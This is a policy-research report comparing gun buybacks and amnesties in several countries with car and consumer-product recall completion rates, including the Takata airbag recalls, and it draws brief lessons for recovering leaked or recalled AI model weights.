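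When American cities run voluntary buybacks at a flat price without an accompanying ban, many of the guns people hand in are small-calibre, obsolete or broken, according to research cited in *Vale a pena pagar para desarmar* (Scorzafave, Soares and Dorigan, 2015), a study of a Brazilian scheme. Owners can also put the money towards a better gun. Without a ban or a cap, a payment may therefore not reduce the number of working guns at all. New Zealand's ban prevented owners from replacing a banned gun with another of the same type, and the cap in New South Wales stops owners who have reached the limit from adding to their collections.

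Scorzafave and colleagues tested whether a flat-price scheme reduced deaths. The Brazilian state of Paraná began paying R$100 for any gun in January 2004, six months before the national campaign, so they compared its municipalities with similar ones elsewhere that had no scheme yet. They found no effect on gun deaths in those six months, but the scheme could have had an effect too small for the study to detect. Paraná took in about 20,000 guns, at most 6.6% of the estimated stock, and that count includes guns that police seized, for which officers earned bonuses.

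### Whether people must give their names

In Brazil's national campaign, which began in July 2004, the government paid R$100 to R$300 for a gun, depending on its type, and officials did not ask where it had come from. Bandeira (2012), in *Campaigns for the Voluntary Surrender of Firearms*, describes "total anonymity" and an amnesty for illegal guns. Anonymity may have been less than total in practice, because Agência Brasil's *Disarmament Campaign* (2004) reports that anyone bringing in an unregistered gun first needed a 24-hour safe-conduct pass from the federal police.

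Brazilian officials had expected 70,000 to 80,000 guns by the end of the year. Viva Rio's *Voluntary Surrender of Firearms* (2010) reports that they had collected 459,855 by October 2005. This was almost six times the forecast, but less than 3% of the 17 million guns that researchers estimated were in the country. Brazil shows that a government can pay people without identifying them. It is unknown how many of those guns people would have kept if the police had taken names.

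New Zealand and Canada wanted to know whom they were paying. Owners in New Zealand had to notify the police and bring their licence and bank account number, under the terms in the Firearms Safety Authority's *prohibited firearms and parts buy back price list* (2022). Named records let police check a claim and pay it safely, but owners have to trust the police to protect those records. In December 2019 a contractor's unauthorised change to New Zealand's buyback system let a gun dealer open 436 people's records, 34 in detail. The police closed public access to the system, but owners kept coming to the collection events.

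Australia let people hand in guns anonymously in 2017, but police matched only about 1% of the guns to reports of theft (154) or reports of missing guns (397). The true share of stolen or missing guns was probably higher, because people who own a gun illegally are unlikely to report its theft.

### Where people can go and what they may keep

Australia's 2017 amnesty ran for three months and paid nothing, and people brought in 57,324 guns. The government aimed it mainly at unregistered guns that owners should have given up or registered after the 1996 reforms, but people could also bring in registered guns they no longer wanted. The National Firearms and Weapons Policy Working Group's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017 Report* (2017) records that only 20,174 of the guns, or 35%, went for destruction, while owners registered 33,044 and sold 4,106 through dealers.

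The chance to keep a gun legally seems to have been the main attraction. Of 743 people who filled in a voluntary survey, 53% gave being able to register a gun as a reason for coming forward, while 28% mentioned a sense of responsibility and 11% wanted to avoid being charged. The survey covers a small, self-selected group, but the registrations are consistent with its results. This is a success for a government that wants to know where guns are, but one that wants them gone can count only about a third of the apparent total.

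New Zealand's alternatives were much narrower, and any alteration had to remove the banned feature permanently. The police did not offer alteration by a gunsmith until mid-September, three months into the scheme, and the Office of the Auditor-General thought they could have done so sooner. By then some owners had presumably surrendered guns they would have preferred to alter.

Dealers took in 65% of the guns in Australia's amnesty but only about 11% in New Zealand. Most of the difference probably comes from the rules rather than from Australians being more reluctant to visit the police. In New South Wales, which had the largest total, people could register or sell a gun only through a dealer, while police stations accepted guns only for destruction. New Zealand's participating dealers took guns for less than three months and competed with the police's own collection events, each of which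 needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. Administering New Zealand's scheme cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the first estimate and about NZ$570 for each gun collected or altered.

Convenience still affects how many guns are handed in. A third of the Australian respondents who had not used an earlier amnesty said they had lacked the time or opportunity. Canada's trial on Cape Breton Island in autumn 2025 had an awkward process and went badly. The Government of Canada (2025) hoped to collect an initial 200 guns. Owners had only from 1 to 15 October to declare theirs, and paper forms had to be postmarked by the 10th. The Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* required them to create an online account with their licence number and date of birth, enter any unregistered gun by hand, wait for approval, supply bank details, book an appointment with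 the police and wait up to 45 business days after inspection for the money.

Unpublished's *Feds say 16 people participated in firearms 'buyback' pilot* (2026) reports that 16 people completed the process, handing in 25 guns for a total of C$26,535. In its published lessons, the Government of Canada promised more time, clearer instructions and a repaired website. These changes were sensible, but its review doesn't include the number of people who began a claim and abandoned it, so nobody can tell how much of the low participation was due to the process rather than to owners not wanting to take part.

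### Deadlines that hold and deadlines that move

Short campaigns have collected guns much faster than open-ended or repeated ones.

| Scheme | Length | Handed in | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2017 | 3 months | 57,324 | 19,100 |
| Australia, permanent amnesty to June 2024 | 36 months | 40,936 | 1,100 |
| Brazil, 2004–2005 | 15 months | 459,855 | 30,000 |
| Brazil, 2008–2009 | 18 months | 30,721 | 1,700 |

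Australia's permanent amnesty began in July 2021, and its total in the table, from the Department of Home Affairs' *Permanent national firearms amnesty*, includes some other weapons. The lack of a deadline is only one possible reason for its slower pace. The 2017 amnesty had already attracted the people most willing to come forward, and it had a national advertising campaign. Advertising seems to have mattered for the permanent amnesty too, since people handed in more than 11,000 guns during its three-month launch campaign, according to Crime Stoppers Australia's *National Firearms Amnesty launch*. After the launch, the flow was slow but fairly steady. Combining the official total with the earlier figures in Sporting Shooter's *Australian national firearms amnesty* gives about 17,500 items in the first year, 12,200 in the second and 11,200 in the third.

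Brazil extended the deadline of its first gun buyback campaign, and in the short run this worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Gun Buyback Exceeds Hopes* reported that officials had collected nearly 130,000 guns by the halfway point of what was then a six-month programme. People handed in about 330,000 more before it closed. The second campaign, three years later, collected guns at about a twentieth of the first one's monthly rate. Owners may have learned to wait for a third, but there are other explanations. The keenest owners had already taken part, and 64% of voters had rejected a ban on gun sales in a referendum at the end of the first campaign. Bandeira calls the second campaign a fiasco and stresses that the government ran it with the police but without civil-society groups.

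An owner's reason to wait can be put into a simple formula. Suppose the government offers a payment *P* today, the owner thinks there is a probability *q* of the same offer next year, and having the gun for another year is worth *v*. Ignoring penalties, the owner does better by waiting if

*v* > (1 − *q*) × *P*

With a payment of $1,000 and a 50% chance of another offer, only owners who value an extra year of ownership at more than $500 should wait. If they are 95% sure of another offer, that threshold falls to $50.

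Economists have studied this problem in tax amnesties, which let people declare unpaid tax with reduced penalties. James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck published a laboratory experiment in 1990 in which volunteers received income, decided how much to report and risked an audit and a fine. Average compliance fell after an amnesty, but rose if tougher enforcement accompanied it. Alm and Beck later examined tax receipts before and after Colorado's 1985 amnesty and found no lasting change in their level or trend. In a 2007 study of American states, Hari Luitel and Russell Sobel found that repeated amnesties brought in less money in the short run and led to losses later.

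The tax findings support the worry about repeating amnesties, though they suggest that a single amnesty does little lasting harm. They apply less well to guns, because people can evade tax again every year, whereas a ban on sales limits how many new banned guns they can acquire. The findings give a clearer warning about the next ban, because owners will remember whether the government kept to the last deadline.

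Canada's repeated extensions have given owners an especially direct incentive to wait, because its amnesty protects licensed owners while they keep their guns. On 30 October 2026, the day the amnesty had been due to end, Wilson (2026), in *REMINDER*, told members of a gun owners' group that they could let the date "come and go without worry". The advice was legally correct. Australia's 2017 amnesty, by contrast, protected people only while they were handing a gun in. Police who found an unregistered gun during an unrelated search could still prosecute the owner, so waiting was risky even while the amnesty was open.

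One objection to short, final deadlines is that they punish people who never heard of them or had nothing to surrender at the time. The Australian survey offers some support for this. Nearly half of respondents had a gun that was an heirloom or came from a dead person's estate, 32% had possessed theirs for less than a year, and some had not known about the gun or had forgotten it. A government can meet most of this objection by ending payment on a fixed date but still accepting guns without penalty, provided that keeping one stays illegal. New South Wales now does something similar, paying licensed owners for a planned 12 months and directing people with unlicensed guns to the permanent, unpaid amnesty.

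Penalties are the hardest term to evaluate. Brazil's law threatened illegal possession with two to four years in prison, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Disarmament Statute (Brazil)*, and Australians who keep unregistered guns can also go to prison. Neither country compared similar owners who faced different penalties. The tax experiment suggests people respond to enforcement after an amnesty, and enforcement depends on the chance of being caught as well as the size of the punishment.

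### Terms for an unauthorised copy of a model

If a developer's model weights leaked and a government asked everyone with a copy to give it up, paying for each copy would be a mistake. Anyone with the weights could make ten copies at almost no cost and send ten friends to claim the money. Gun buybacks that pay a flat price also attract junk guns, but owners at least have to find those guns first. A government could more safely pay for something that people can't duplicate, for example by refunding a business once for a product it must stop using.

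Anonymity would make false claims even easier and would prevent inspectors from checking on people later. But someone who downloaded stolen weights may be afraid to give their name. An unpaid, anonymous channel could at least collect information about where copies are circulating.

Offering a repaired model, or access to a hosted one, in exchange for deletion would be the equivalent of New Zealand's use of gunsmiths. Permits could let researchers keep a copy on secured machines. Both would make compliance easier for people with a legitimate use, and permits would give the government a list of some remaining copies. However, the government would have to count those copies as still in existence, as with Australia's registered guns.

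A short deadline is reasonable for business customers whom the developer can contact individually. But someone who finds the file on an old backup two years later needs a way to report or delete it without being prosecuted, and the Australian rule of protecting surrender but not possession would suit that case. Penalties would work best against people who use the model openly, because a public website running the model is much easier to find than a copy on a disconnected computer. For a holder with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, a $100,000 fine has an expected cost of only $100.

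Handing in the weights would prove very little because, unlike someone who surrenders a gun, a person who brings in a hard drive can keep an identical copy. Technicians can confirm that the file is the leaked model, but they can't tell from it how many other copies exist. Deleting the weights takes seconds and needs no collection event, but it is just as hard to verify. A government could require a signed declaration and punish false ones, and inspectors could search a company's servers, backups and usage logs. These measures might give reasonable assurance that a business had stopped running the model, though they would not rule out a copy that an employee had taken home.

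## How many recalled cars and consumer products are repaired or returned

Many gun owners refuse a buyback because they want to keep the gun. Owners of a faulty car or heater have less reason to refuse a recall, since hardly anyone wants the defect and the repair or refund is normally free. Product recalls therefore give an idea of how much stays in use when most owners don't object but may never hear of the recall or get round to acting on it.

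The best records cover cars in the United States, where carmakers must write to the registered owners of recalled vehicles, offer a free remedy and report their progress to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 73.4% for vehicle recalls that began in 2024. Over the previous ten years the rate varied between 61.5% and 73.0%.

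### How NHTSA calculates the rate for cars

The agency leaves vehicles that no longer need a repair out of the denominator. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

"Remedied" includes cars that a mechanic inspected and found to need no work. If a carmaker recalls 100,000 cars, repairs 60,000 and reports 10,000 as scrapped or exported, the rate is 67% rather than 60%, because those 10,000 are deducted from the total. NHTSA can't verify the repairs or deductions that manufacturers report.

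The agency normally takes the rate from the fifth quarterly report after a remedy becomes available. Owners can still bring cars in after that, since vehicle recalls don't expire. The newest year's rate is also provisional, because a recall with fewer than five reports counts only if it has already reached 100%. NHTSA's *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025) put the rate for 2023 at 69.2%. The next edition lowered that to 67.0% but slightly raised the rate for 2022.

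Average completion rates tend to be lower when large recalls are given more weight. The weighted average for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 is 65.8%, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). For the major makers of cars and light trucks between 2010 and 2022, the weighted average is about 61%, partly because of the very large Takata airbag recalls, which included many old cars. Roughly a third of recalled vehicles therefore remain unrepaired more than a year after a remedy becomes available.

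Child seats have usually done far worse.

| Year the recall began | Vehicles | Child seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.5% | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 72.6% | 9.7% |
| 2023 | 67.0% | 20.6% |
| 2024 | 73.4% | 57.3% |

Rates for tyres and other vehicle equipment stayed between 5% and 40% over the same four years. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to registration. Nearly every car owner registers with a state motor vehicle department, so carmakers can look up their names and addresses, whereas a parent who buys a child seat may leave no record. The 57.3% rate for child seats in 2024 doesn't fit this explanation well. It may come from one or two unusually successful recalls, since most years have few child-seat recalls, and it could change as slower recalls enter the average.

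An older change in the law is better evidence that registration matters. From March 1993, manufacturers had to include a postage-paid registration card with each new child seat. NHTSA estimates that registration rose from 3% to an average of 27% in 1996 to 2000. The repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%, according to NHTSA's *Child Safety Seat Registration Proves Effective in Notifying Owners of Recalls* (2003). If the cards caused the whole increase, registering another 24% of seats led to the repair of another 7.7%, or about one extra repair for every three extra registrations. Other things also changed during those years, so this is only a rough guide to how much a customer list helps. Safe Kids (2015), a child-safety organisation, found that only 42% of families sent their cards back, even though doing so was free.

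### Why old cars stay unrepaired

Registration can't be the whole explanation for cars, because owners of old cars have to register them too and still respond much less.

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Completion rate, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

Manufacturers don't report repairs by model year, so NHTSA classifies each recall by its oldest vehicle. Many of the recalls in the bottom row also include newer cars, whose owners are more likely to respond, so the rate for the old cars alone is probably below 34%.

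New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer has the first buyer's phone number. As a car ages, people sell it, move house and switch to independent garages. NHTSA reported to Congress that up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address each year. At that rate, an initially perfect address list would be right for only 34% of those vehicles after three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). One carmaker found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its letters. When canvassers visited owners at home in a pilot, they found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

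Resale makes repair less likely. American law forbids the sale of new cars with outstanding recalls, but it lets dealers, except rental companies, sell used cars that have them. The buyer may therefore not be told about the defect, and the manufacturer may keep sending recall notices to the previous owner.

Inconvenience also discourages people who have received the letter. When the monitor of the Takata recalls surveyed owners in 2018, 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair. Only half were willing to travel up to 10 miles for one. Many owners have just one car, or use it for work, so a free repair can still cost them a day's wages.

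Owners also lose interest when a remedy isn't available yet. Where carmakers offered one within 60 days of reporting the defect, the weighted completion rate was about 67%, but it fell to about 45% where the wait exceeded a year. Some of that difference may come from the Takata recalls, which involved old cars and a shortage of parts. Long waits are common in big recalls. Between 2021 and 2025, carmakers had a final remedy ready within two months for 79% of recalls, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles.

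It is less clear how much the seriousness of a defect affects completion. NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors of completion, including whether the description of the risk mentioned death, injury, crashes or fire, and whether the manufacturer had issued a special warning, such as not to drive the car. The three that predicted completion best were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer and the delay before a remedy. Owners may still respond to danger, since the wording is a poor measure of how much danger they perceive. A recall over an incorrect tyre-pressure label, for example, might mention a crash without alarming anyone. NHTSA also has no data on owners' incomes or where they live. Its model came within ten percentage points of the true rate for only 61% of recalls, so much of the variation remains unexplained.

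### Products in warehouses and products in homes

For household goods, the best American evidence is a staff analysis by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products from toys to furnaces. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) says the analysis covered 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016, although the agency's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives the starting year as 2014. The cases involved product defects rather than breaches of specific safety rules. Staff divided the number of items that companies reported correcting by the number they had distributed.

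The overall correction rate was about 65%, close to the rate for cars, but it was far higher for businesses than for consumers. Manufacturers, distributors and shops corrected most of the items they still held, with manufacturers correcting around 90% in 2016, while consumers corrected about 6% of theirs.

The 6% figure is therefore genuine, but it is old and covers only the items that consumers had. An example shows how it fits with the 65%. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 700 are still in warehouses and shops and 300 are in people's homes. If it recovers 90% of the unsold heaters and 6% of those in homes, it gets back 630 + 18 = 648 heaters, or 65%. It has still not recovered 282 of the 300 heaters in homes, where they could start a fire. A company that catches a defect before most of its stock has sold will report a high completion rate even if hardly any customers respond.

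When a company could contact all or nearly all of its customers directly, about 50% of the items in consumers' hands were corrected, compared with 6% when it relied on a press release. If people who heard of a recall from the news were as likely to respond as people who got a letter or email, the average press release would have reached only 12% of owners (6% ÷ 50%). The true reach may be higher, because products whose sellers keep customer lists are often more expensive, which gives their owners more reason to respond.

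Price, or something closely related to it, clearly affected the consumer rate, which rose from 4% for products under $20 to about 32% for those costing $10,000 or more. The rate dipped to 15% for products between $1,000 and $4,999, but it would have been about 33% without one badly performing recall of about 1.6 million items.

CPSC found that correction rates were lower when its staff had made a preliminary finding of a hazard than in its "fast track" cases, which it described as having a low hazard or none. Companies in the fast-track scheme agree to act quickly, so their cooperation may explain the difference better than their customers' attitudes do.

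Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, which people wear to call for help, were exceptions, with very high correction rates. Each recall covered about 200,000 devices that might not work. CPSC attributes the high rates to the seriousness of the defect and to the companies having direct contact details for every customer. The two recalls raised the correction rate for the whole personal-care category, which also includes hair dryers and curling irons, to about 30%.

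Makers of medical equipment don't always have such good customer records. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, mostly for sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down and enter the patient's airway. Equipment suppliers, rather than Philips, often had the patients' details, so Philips asked users to register their machines. In March 2022 the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines and devices regulator, ordered Philips to notify people again because it judged the company's efforts inadequate and thought many users were probably still unaware of the recall. Philips measured its progress in replacing machines as a share of those registered, which left out any machine whose owner had never registered it.

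European evidence also suggests that recall notices fail to reach most people. *Product recalls*, a page from the OECD, an international economic organisation, reports that response rates in some countries are as low as 3%. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) reports that a third of consumers keep using a dangerous product after seeing a recall notice, which implies that two-thirds stop. Response rates are therefore probably low both because few owners see the notices and because many deal with the product without telling anyone. The study also reports that six in ten Europeans don't know that registering a product makes it easier to warn them about problems.

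### A $15 product and the owners who threw it away

Suppose a company has sold 100,000 candle holders that cost $15 each and can catch fire. Most of the sales were in cash, and the company has no list of buyers. It issues a press release offering a refund. At the 4% rate that CPSC found for products under $20, buyers would claim refunds for 4,000 candle holders.

If the press release reached 12% of buyers, a third of those it reached claimed the refund. A bigger refund could therefore raise the completion rate to 12% at most. The other two-thirds may have thought it easier to throw the product away than to find the packaging, fill in a form and wait for $15.

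The 96,000 candle holders that were not returned may not all still be in use. Suppose buyers had broken or thrown away 40,000 before the recall, and threw away another 1,000 after reading about it. Counting those 1,000 and the 4,000 returned, the recall would have removed 5,000 of the 60,000 that still existed, leaving 55,000 in people's homes. That removal rate of 8% is twice the official rate but still very low.

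Nobody knows how many owners throw away a recalled product without reporting it. CPSC staff called this information extremely hard to get and noted that some owners keep a product but change how they use it. Someone might keep a recalled candle holder, for example, but never light a candle in it. In *Policy guidance on maximising product recall effectiveness*, written for the OECD, Burdon and Gupta (2020) warn against relying solely on the ratio of items returned to items supplied. They suggest that companies and governments also consider how many recalled products consumers have thrown away, how long the product normally lasts and how many injuries happen after the announcement. A survey of buyers could give a rough estimate of disposals if the company can find some buyers to ask.

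Other errors make a recall look more successful than it was. CPSC knows how many consumers asked for a repair kit but not how many installed it. With cars, the deductions for unavailable vehicles can be wrong. NHTSA reports that inconsistent state records cause some vehicles that are changing hands to be listed as unreachable, and in the Takata recalls up to 30% of the older vehicles were listed that way for various reasons. Some will have been wrecks, but deducting a car that someone still drives raises the completion rate without any repair.

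Companies don't always file the reports, either. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, looked at consumer-product recalls that closed between February 2016 and May 2020 and found that only 61% of the companies had submitted their monthly progress reports more than three-quarters of the time. The danger can also continue after a case closes. In three of the 865 cases that CPSC analysed, people died after the company had announced the recall.

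### Who knows where the AI copies are

The useful comparison for AI is between recalls in which somebody can identify who has the product now and recalls in which nobody can. The products themselves, such as cars and candle holders, have little in common with an AI model on a company's server.

| What the recalling company knows | Completion in product recalls | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| The item is still with the maker | About 90% | A copy on the maker's own servers |
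| Current contact details for nearly every holder | About 50% for consumer goods; 84% for cars up to three years old | A copy licensed to a business that still gets support |
| Out-of-date details for many holders | 34% where the oldest cars are ten years old or more | A copy sold years ago, or through a reseller |
| No list of holders | 4% for products under $20; 6% for recalls by press release | Weights that anyone could download |

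These percentages don't apply directly to AI models. A maker that hosts its own model can do better than 90%, because part of the shortfall in warehouses came from stolen goods and outdated stock counts. Deleting a model is also easier for a business than taking a car to a dealer. But a business that relies on a model may be reluctant to delete it, whereas the owner of a recalled car gets it back in working order.

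Knowing who bought a copy of a model is also less useful than knowing who is responsible for it now. The employee who signed the contract may have left, or the company may have merged with another or moved the model to a contractor's machines. Like a carmaker, an AI developer would need to keep its list up to date as long as copies remained in use. Regular support calls and licence renewals would help with this, much as servicing does for new cars.

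Some people won't recognise that a recall applies to them. CPSC advises a company with a faulty part inside a furnace to recall the furnace by its brand and model, because householders know which furnace they own but not which parts it contains. Similarly, many people who use AI in office software or a hospital system know the product's name but not the model inside, which may come from a different company and not be named on the screen. A notice that gave only the model's name could miss most of its users, so the developer would need a list of the products that contain it.

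Some owners throw away recalled products without reporting it. Similarly, many people who download a model probably try it once, or delete it to free up space, and never tell the publisher. Assuming that every copy without a confirmed deletion was still in use would therefore overstate how many copies people were running. But a model file forgotten on a backup drive still works, whereas a candle holder in a landfill can no longer start a house fire.

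## Tests and comparisons of notices, rewards and penalties in product recalls

A completion rate shows how many owners responded to a recall, but not why. Companies that write better letters may also have newer products or better customer lists, so comparing their recalls can mislead. The best test would send different notices to randomly chosen groups of owners and count the repairs in each group, but such trials are very rare. NHTSA told Congress in April 2026 that vehicle recalls lack the peer-reviewed research on changing people's behaviour that fields such as public health have.

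### Wording, channel and sender

*Insights into product recall effectiveness* (BEIS, 2020) describes a randomised online experiment by the British government in which 3,024 people each read one of four notices about an imaginary washer-dryer that could catch fire. One notice was plain, and each of the others added either a picture of the danger, a clear list of steps to take, or a line telling readers that the recall probably affected them. The version people read made no significant difference to how likely they said they were to respond, or to how many asked for more information (39% to 44%). People who saw the list of steps said they would respond a little sooner, and those who saw the picture were more distressed.

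The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants already had the notice in front of them, whereas people may throw away a real letter unread. Most participants also said they were extremely likely to respond, which left little room for a better notice to increase responses. BEIS puts the usual response rate to real recalls at 10% to 20%.

A recalling company with a customer list could test different recall letters on real customers and count the repairs that follow. *Addressing redress letters* (2018), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a similar trial by a firm that wrote to customers who might have received unsuitable advice. The firm tested four variants against its own letter and measured how many people replied.

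Statistical studies of past recalls are harder to interpret. Bae (2023) found higher repair rates for American car recalls whose letters used words such as "death", but those letters usually concern worse defects. Bae also found higher rates where letters used the phrase "free of charge". The second result is more informative, because carmakers can't charge for recall repairs anyway, so owners can't learn anything about the defect from the phrase. *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) reports that an online NHTSA campaign raised compliance, especially for airbag recalls, and worked better when the press covered a recall.

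Most of the other evidence comes from the recalls of Takata airbags, whose inflators can explode in a minor crash and throw metal fragments at people in the car. John Buretta, the independent monitor of the American recalls, worked with carmakers on new ways to reach owners. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2018) reports some of the results. One carmaker started sending its existing message by certified mail, and its fortnightly repairs immediately rose by 250%, although the cars had been under recall for at least three years. Another mailed a photograph of an injured victim, and repairs nearly doubled. The British picture had no such effect, perhaps because a real letter first has to get someone's attention. Neither carmaker had a comparison group, so other publicity may have contributed to the increases.

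A third carmaker repeatedly told owners of its highest-risk vehicles not to drive them, and at one point sent five brightly coloured postcards in five days. After ten months, 83% of the vehicles had completed the recall. Over the first six months, the rise in completion was 275% larger than for lower-risk vehicles of the same model and year. NHTSA gives almost identical figures for the 2006 Ford Ranger, which went from 6% to 82% between January and October 2018. The comparison with lower-risk vehicles makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, but it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the warning not to drive.

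The best evidence on who should send a recall notice comes from letters bearing the logo of a state's motor vehicle department. By November 2020, such letters had gone to more than 6.5 million owners in 18 states. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) compares repairs in some of these states with repairs in states that sent none. After the letters, repairs ran about 200% above the expected level in both Arkansas and Ohio. The states were not chosen at random, but nationwide publicity is unlikely to explain the increase because it would also have reached the comparison states.

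Even a large percentage increase in repairs may fix few of the remaining cars, because the increase usually lasts only about four weeks. Suppose 100,000 cars are still unrepaired and owners normally bring in 500 a fortnight. A letter that triples that rate for four weeks would bring in an extra 2,000 cars, or 2% of those remaining. One carmaker's postcards got a 540% higher response when local dealers sent them, but the response was still no more than about 3%.

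No published trial seems to have compared texting owners with sending them letters. Some carmakers found that the repair completion rate was twice as high for cars with a phone number on file, but those owners had probably also dealt with the company more recently. In Virginia, a toll-road operator emailed about 37,000 account holders, and repairs rose more than eightfold. The operator needed working contact details to bill them, so the increase may have come from better addresses rather than from the use of email.

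Another of Buretta's comparisons supports that explanation. A carmaker's letters led to repairs of 13% to 20% of the cars when it used addresses from an insurance company, but under 2% when it used registration records. Part of the gap arises because insured cars are more likely to be on the road. Still, no change of wording in these studies made as large a difference, which suggests that a company should correct its address list before it rewrites its letter.

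### Personal visits, convenience and money

Visiting owners at home worked well when canvassers found the right person. In the first trial, in Houston in 2016, 85% of the owners they spoke to booked a repair. But about half of the registration details were wrong, so canvassers who visited 1,000 addresses would find at most 500 owners and book at most 425 repairs. Other records, such as utility bills, identified the right owner on up to 45% of later attempts, which could add about 190 bookings. The number of completed repairs would be lower, because some owners would be out and others would miss their appointments.

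Making the repair easier also seems to help. One carmaker took part in two canvassing trials but offered to repair cars at the owner's home in only one of them. Completion was 11 percentage points higher in that trial, though owners in that area may also have been easier to persuade.

The most striking result for business customers comes from a carmaker that identified everyone who owned at least five of its vehicles, found the person responsible for safety at each business, and arranged repairs around the business's work. The share of these fleet vehicles that had been repaired rose from about 30% to 98% in a year. There was no comparison group, but the rise is far larger than other carmakers were achieving at the time.

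The evidence on paying owners to get recall repairs is much weaker. NHTSA reports that gift cards and service rebates had varying success but gives no figures. In carmakers' focus groups, owners overwhelmingly preferred a repair at home to cash for visiting a dealer, though people don't always act on such preferences.

Paying intermediaries may be more effective. Three carmakers paid independent garages that spotted recalled cars, and had completion rates near 50%, two to three times those of carmakers whose garage schemes paid nothing. The carmakers chose whether to pay, so those that did may have been more committed to their recalls and done better for other reasons.

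### Takata recalls in the United States and Australia

The Takata recalls also allow a comparison of how the same defect was handled under different rules. *Takata Recall Update* reports that American carmakers had fixed only 22.5% of 23.4 million recalled airbags by October 2015. The following month NHTSA began coordinating the recalls. It grouped cars by risk and set deadlines for starting each stage, but it could not make owners get a repair.

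In early 2018 the Australian government ordered a compulsory recall, which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission oversaw. Carmakers had schedules for replacements and had to account for every affected car by 31 December 2020. Most states could also refuse to register an unrepaired car. *Behavioural economics?* (McIntyre and Buckingham-Jones, 2021) describes how the order led 23 competing brands to campaign together.

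The table gives the share of airbags or cars that carmakers had dealt with in each country.

| Date | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| July–October 2018 | 61% | 48% |
| December 2019–January 2020 | 69% | 92% |
| December 2020 | 79% | 98% |

The 2018 figures come from Buretta's count of repaired and unrepaired inflators and from FCAI's *Takata Airbag Recall website launched*, an Australian industry statement that 1.6 million cars still needed new inflators. For the second row, Axios (2020) gives 36 million repaired and 15.9 million unrepaired airbags in the United States, and ACCC's *More than 250,000 vehicles with defective Takata airbags remaining for replacement* gives 3.56 million repaired and 300,000 unrepaired in Australia. The last row uses Buretta's rate for the ten longest-running American priority groups and a report from the motoring site carsales that 65,000 Australian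 cars remained.

Australia therefore started behind the United States and overtook it within about 18 months. The United States lagged partly because carmakers added almost 10 million inflators to the American recalls in January 2019 and had little time to replace them. The American recalls were also about 16 times as large as Australia's, so carmakers had to find many more parts and owners.

ACCC's *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall* gives a final completion rate of 99.9% for about 3.06 million cars in Australia. That rate counts as complete 312,000 cars that still had their old airbags.

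| Reason for counting the car as complete | Cars |
|---|---|
| Written off or stolen | 118,020 |
| Unregistered for more than two years | 94,927 |
| Owner did not respond | 58,198 |
| Carmaker could not contact owner | 40,741 |

Carmakers replaced the airbags in about 90% of the cars. Excluding cars that were written off, stolen or long unregistered, roughly as NHTSA's formula does, raises the rate to 97%. That is an excellent result, but ACCC (2021) explains that a carmaker could count an unresponsive owner's car as complete once it had met its duties to communicate, so some of the last few per cent reflects attempts to reach owners rather than replaced airbags.

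More than 4.8 million vehicles recalled in the United States over Takata airbags, about 12% of the total, were still on the road unrepaired, according to 2026 figures from the vehicle-history company CARFAX cited in Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*. In February 2026 the maker of Chrysler and Jeep told owners of its remaining 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026).

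### What registration bans added

NHTSA credits Australia's 99.9% to the registration bans, but evidence from places without a ban suggests that the duties on carmakers produced much of that result. New Zealand also ordered a compulsory recall of cars with "alpha" inflators, the most dangerous type. At one stage, NZTA's *Takata Alpha airbags compulsory recall* told vehicle inspectors not to fail cars for being under recall. Faafoi's *Takata recall ending with new enforcement approach* reports that after 20 months, carmakers and importers had repaired 85% of the affected cars, and 96% of those first sold new in New Zealand.

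In February 2019, Victoria was the only Australian state without a registration ban, according to Charlwood (2019) in *NSW bans cars fitted with faulty Takata airbags*. When Victoria later prepared to impose one, just over 400 cars registered there still had alpha airbags, according to AfMA's *Victoria acts to take deadly airbags off our roads*. Australia had 19,500 alpha inflators left in July 2018. If a fifth of them were in Victoria, carmakers had dealt with about 90% of that fifth before the state acted, using letters, calls and home visits. Some owners may have responded because they expected a ban.

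The bans were probably most useful for the last few owners. In New South Wales, the transport authority contacted owners only if the manufacturer couldn't. NSW Government's *Takata airbag recall* says the authority's warning letter gave them 28 days to replace the airbag. An owner who has ignored dozens of letters may well respond to the threat of losing the use of the car.

Germany can take unrepaired cars off the road in other recalls too. Its vehicle regulator sends reminders, and an owner who still doesn't comply loses the car's registration. Carmakers must confirm that parts are available before a recall begins, so owners are less likely to lose their registration because of a missing part. NHTSA gives no German completion rate, so the size of the penalty's effect is unclear.

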